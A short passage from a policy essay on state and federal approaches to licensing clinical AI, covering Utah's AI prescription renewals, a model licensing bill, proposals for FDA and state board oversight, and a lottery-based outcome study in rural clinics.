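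States are already acting on clinical AI. Penn LDI has criticised Utah's decision to let an AI system renew some prescriptions, questioning whether existing law allows it and whether it is wise. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would have each state license AI according to whether it informs or acts alone and how serious the patient's condition is. Under the bill, rules must also not protect human clinicians from competition. Bergman wants a national standard that binds the states but lets them regulate matters such as supervision and insurance. Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* describes an alternative that would keep the FDA in charge of checks before sale and give state medical boards continuing oversight.

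Whichever body issued the licences could use the supervised stage to measure patient outcomes. A rural clinic with too few supervisors to offer everyone an AI visit could assign the visits by lottery, then compare those patients' health with that of people who waited weeks or drove hours to see a doctor.
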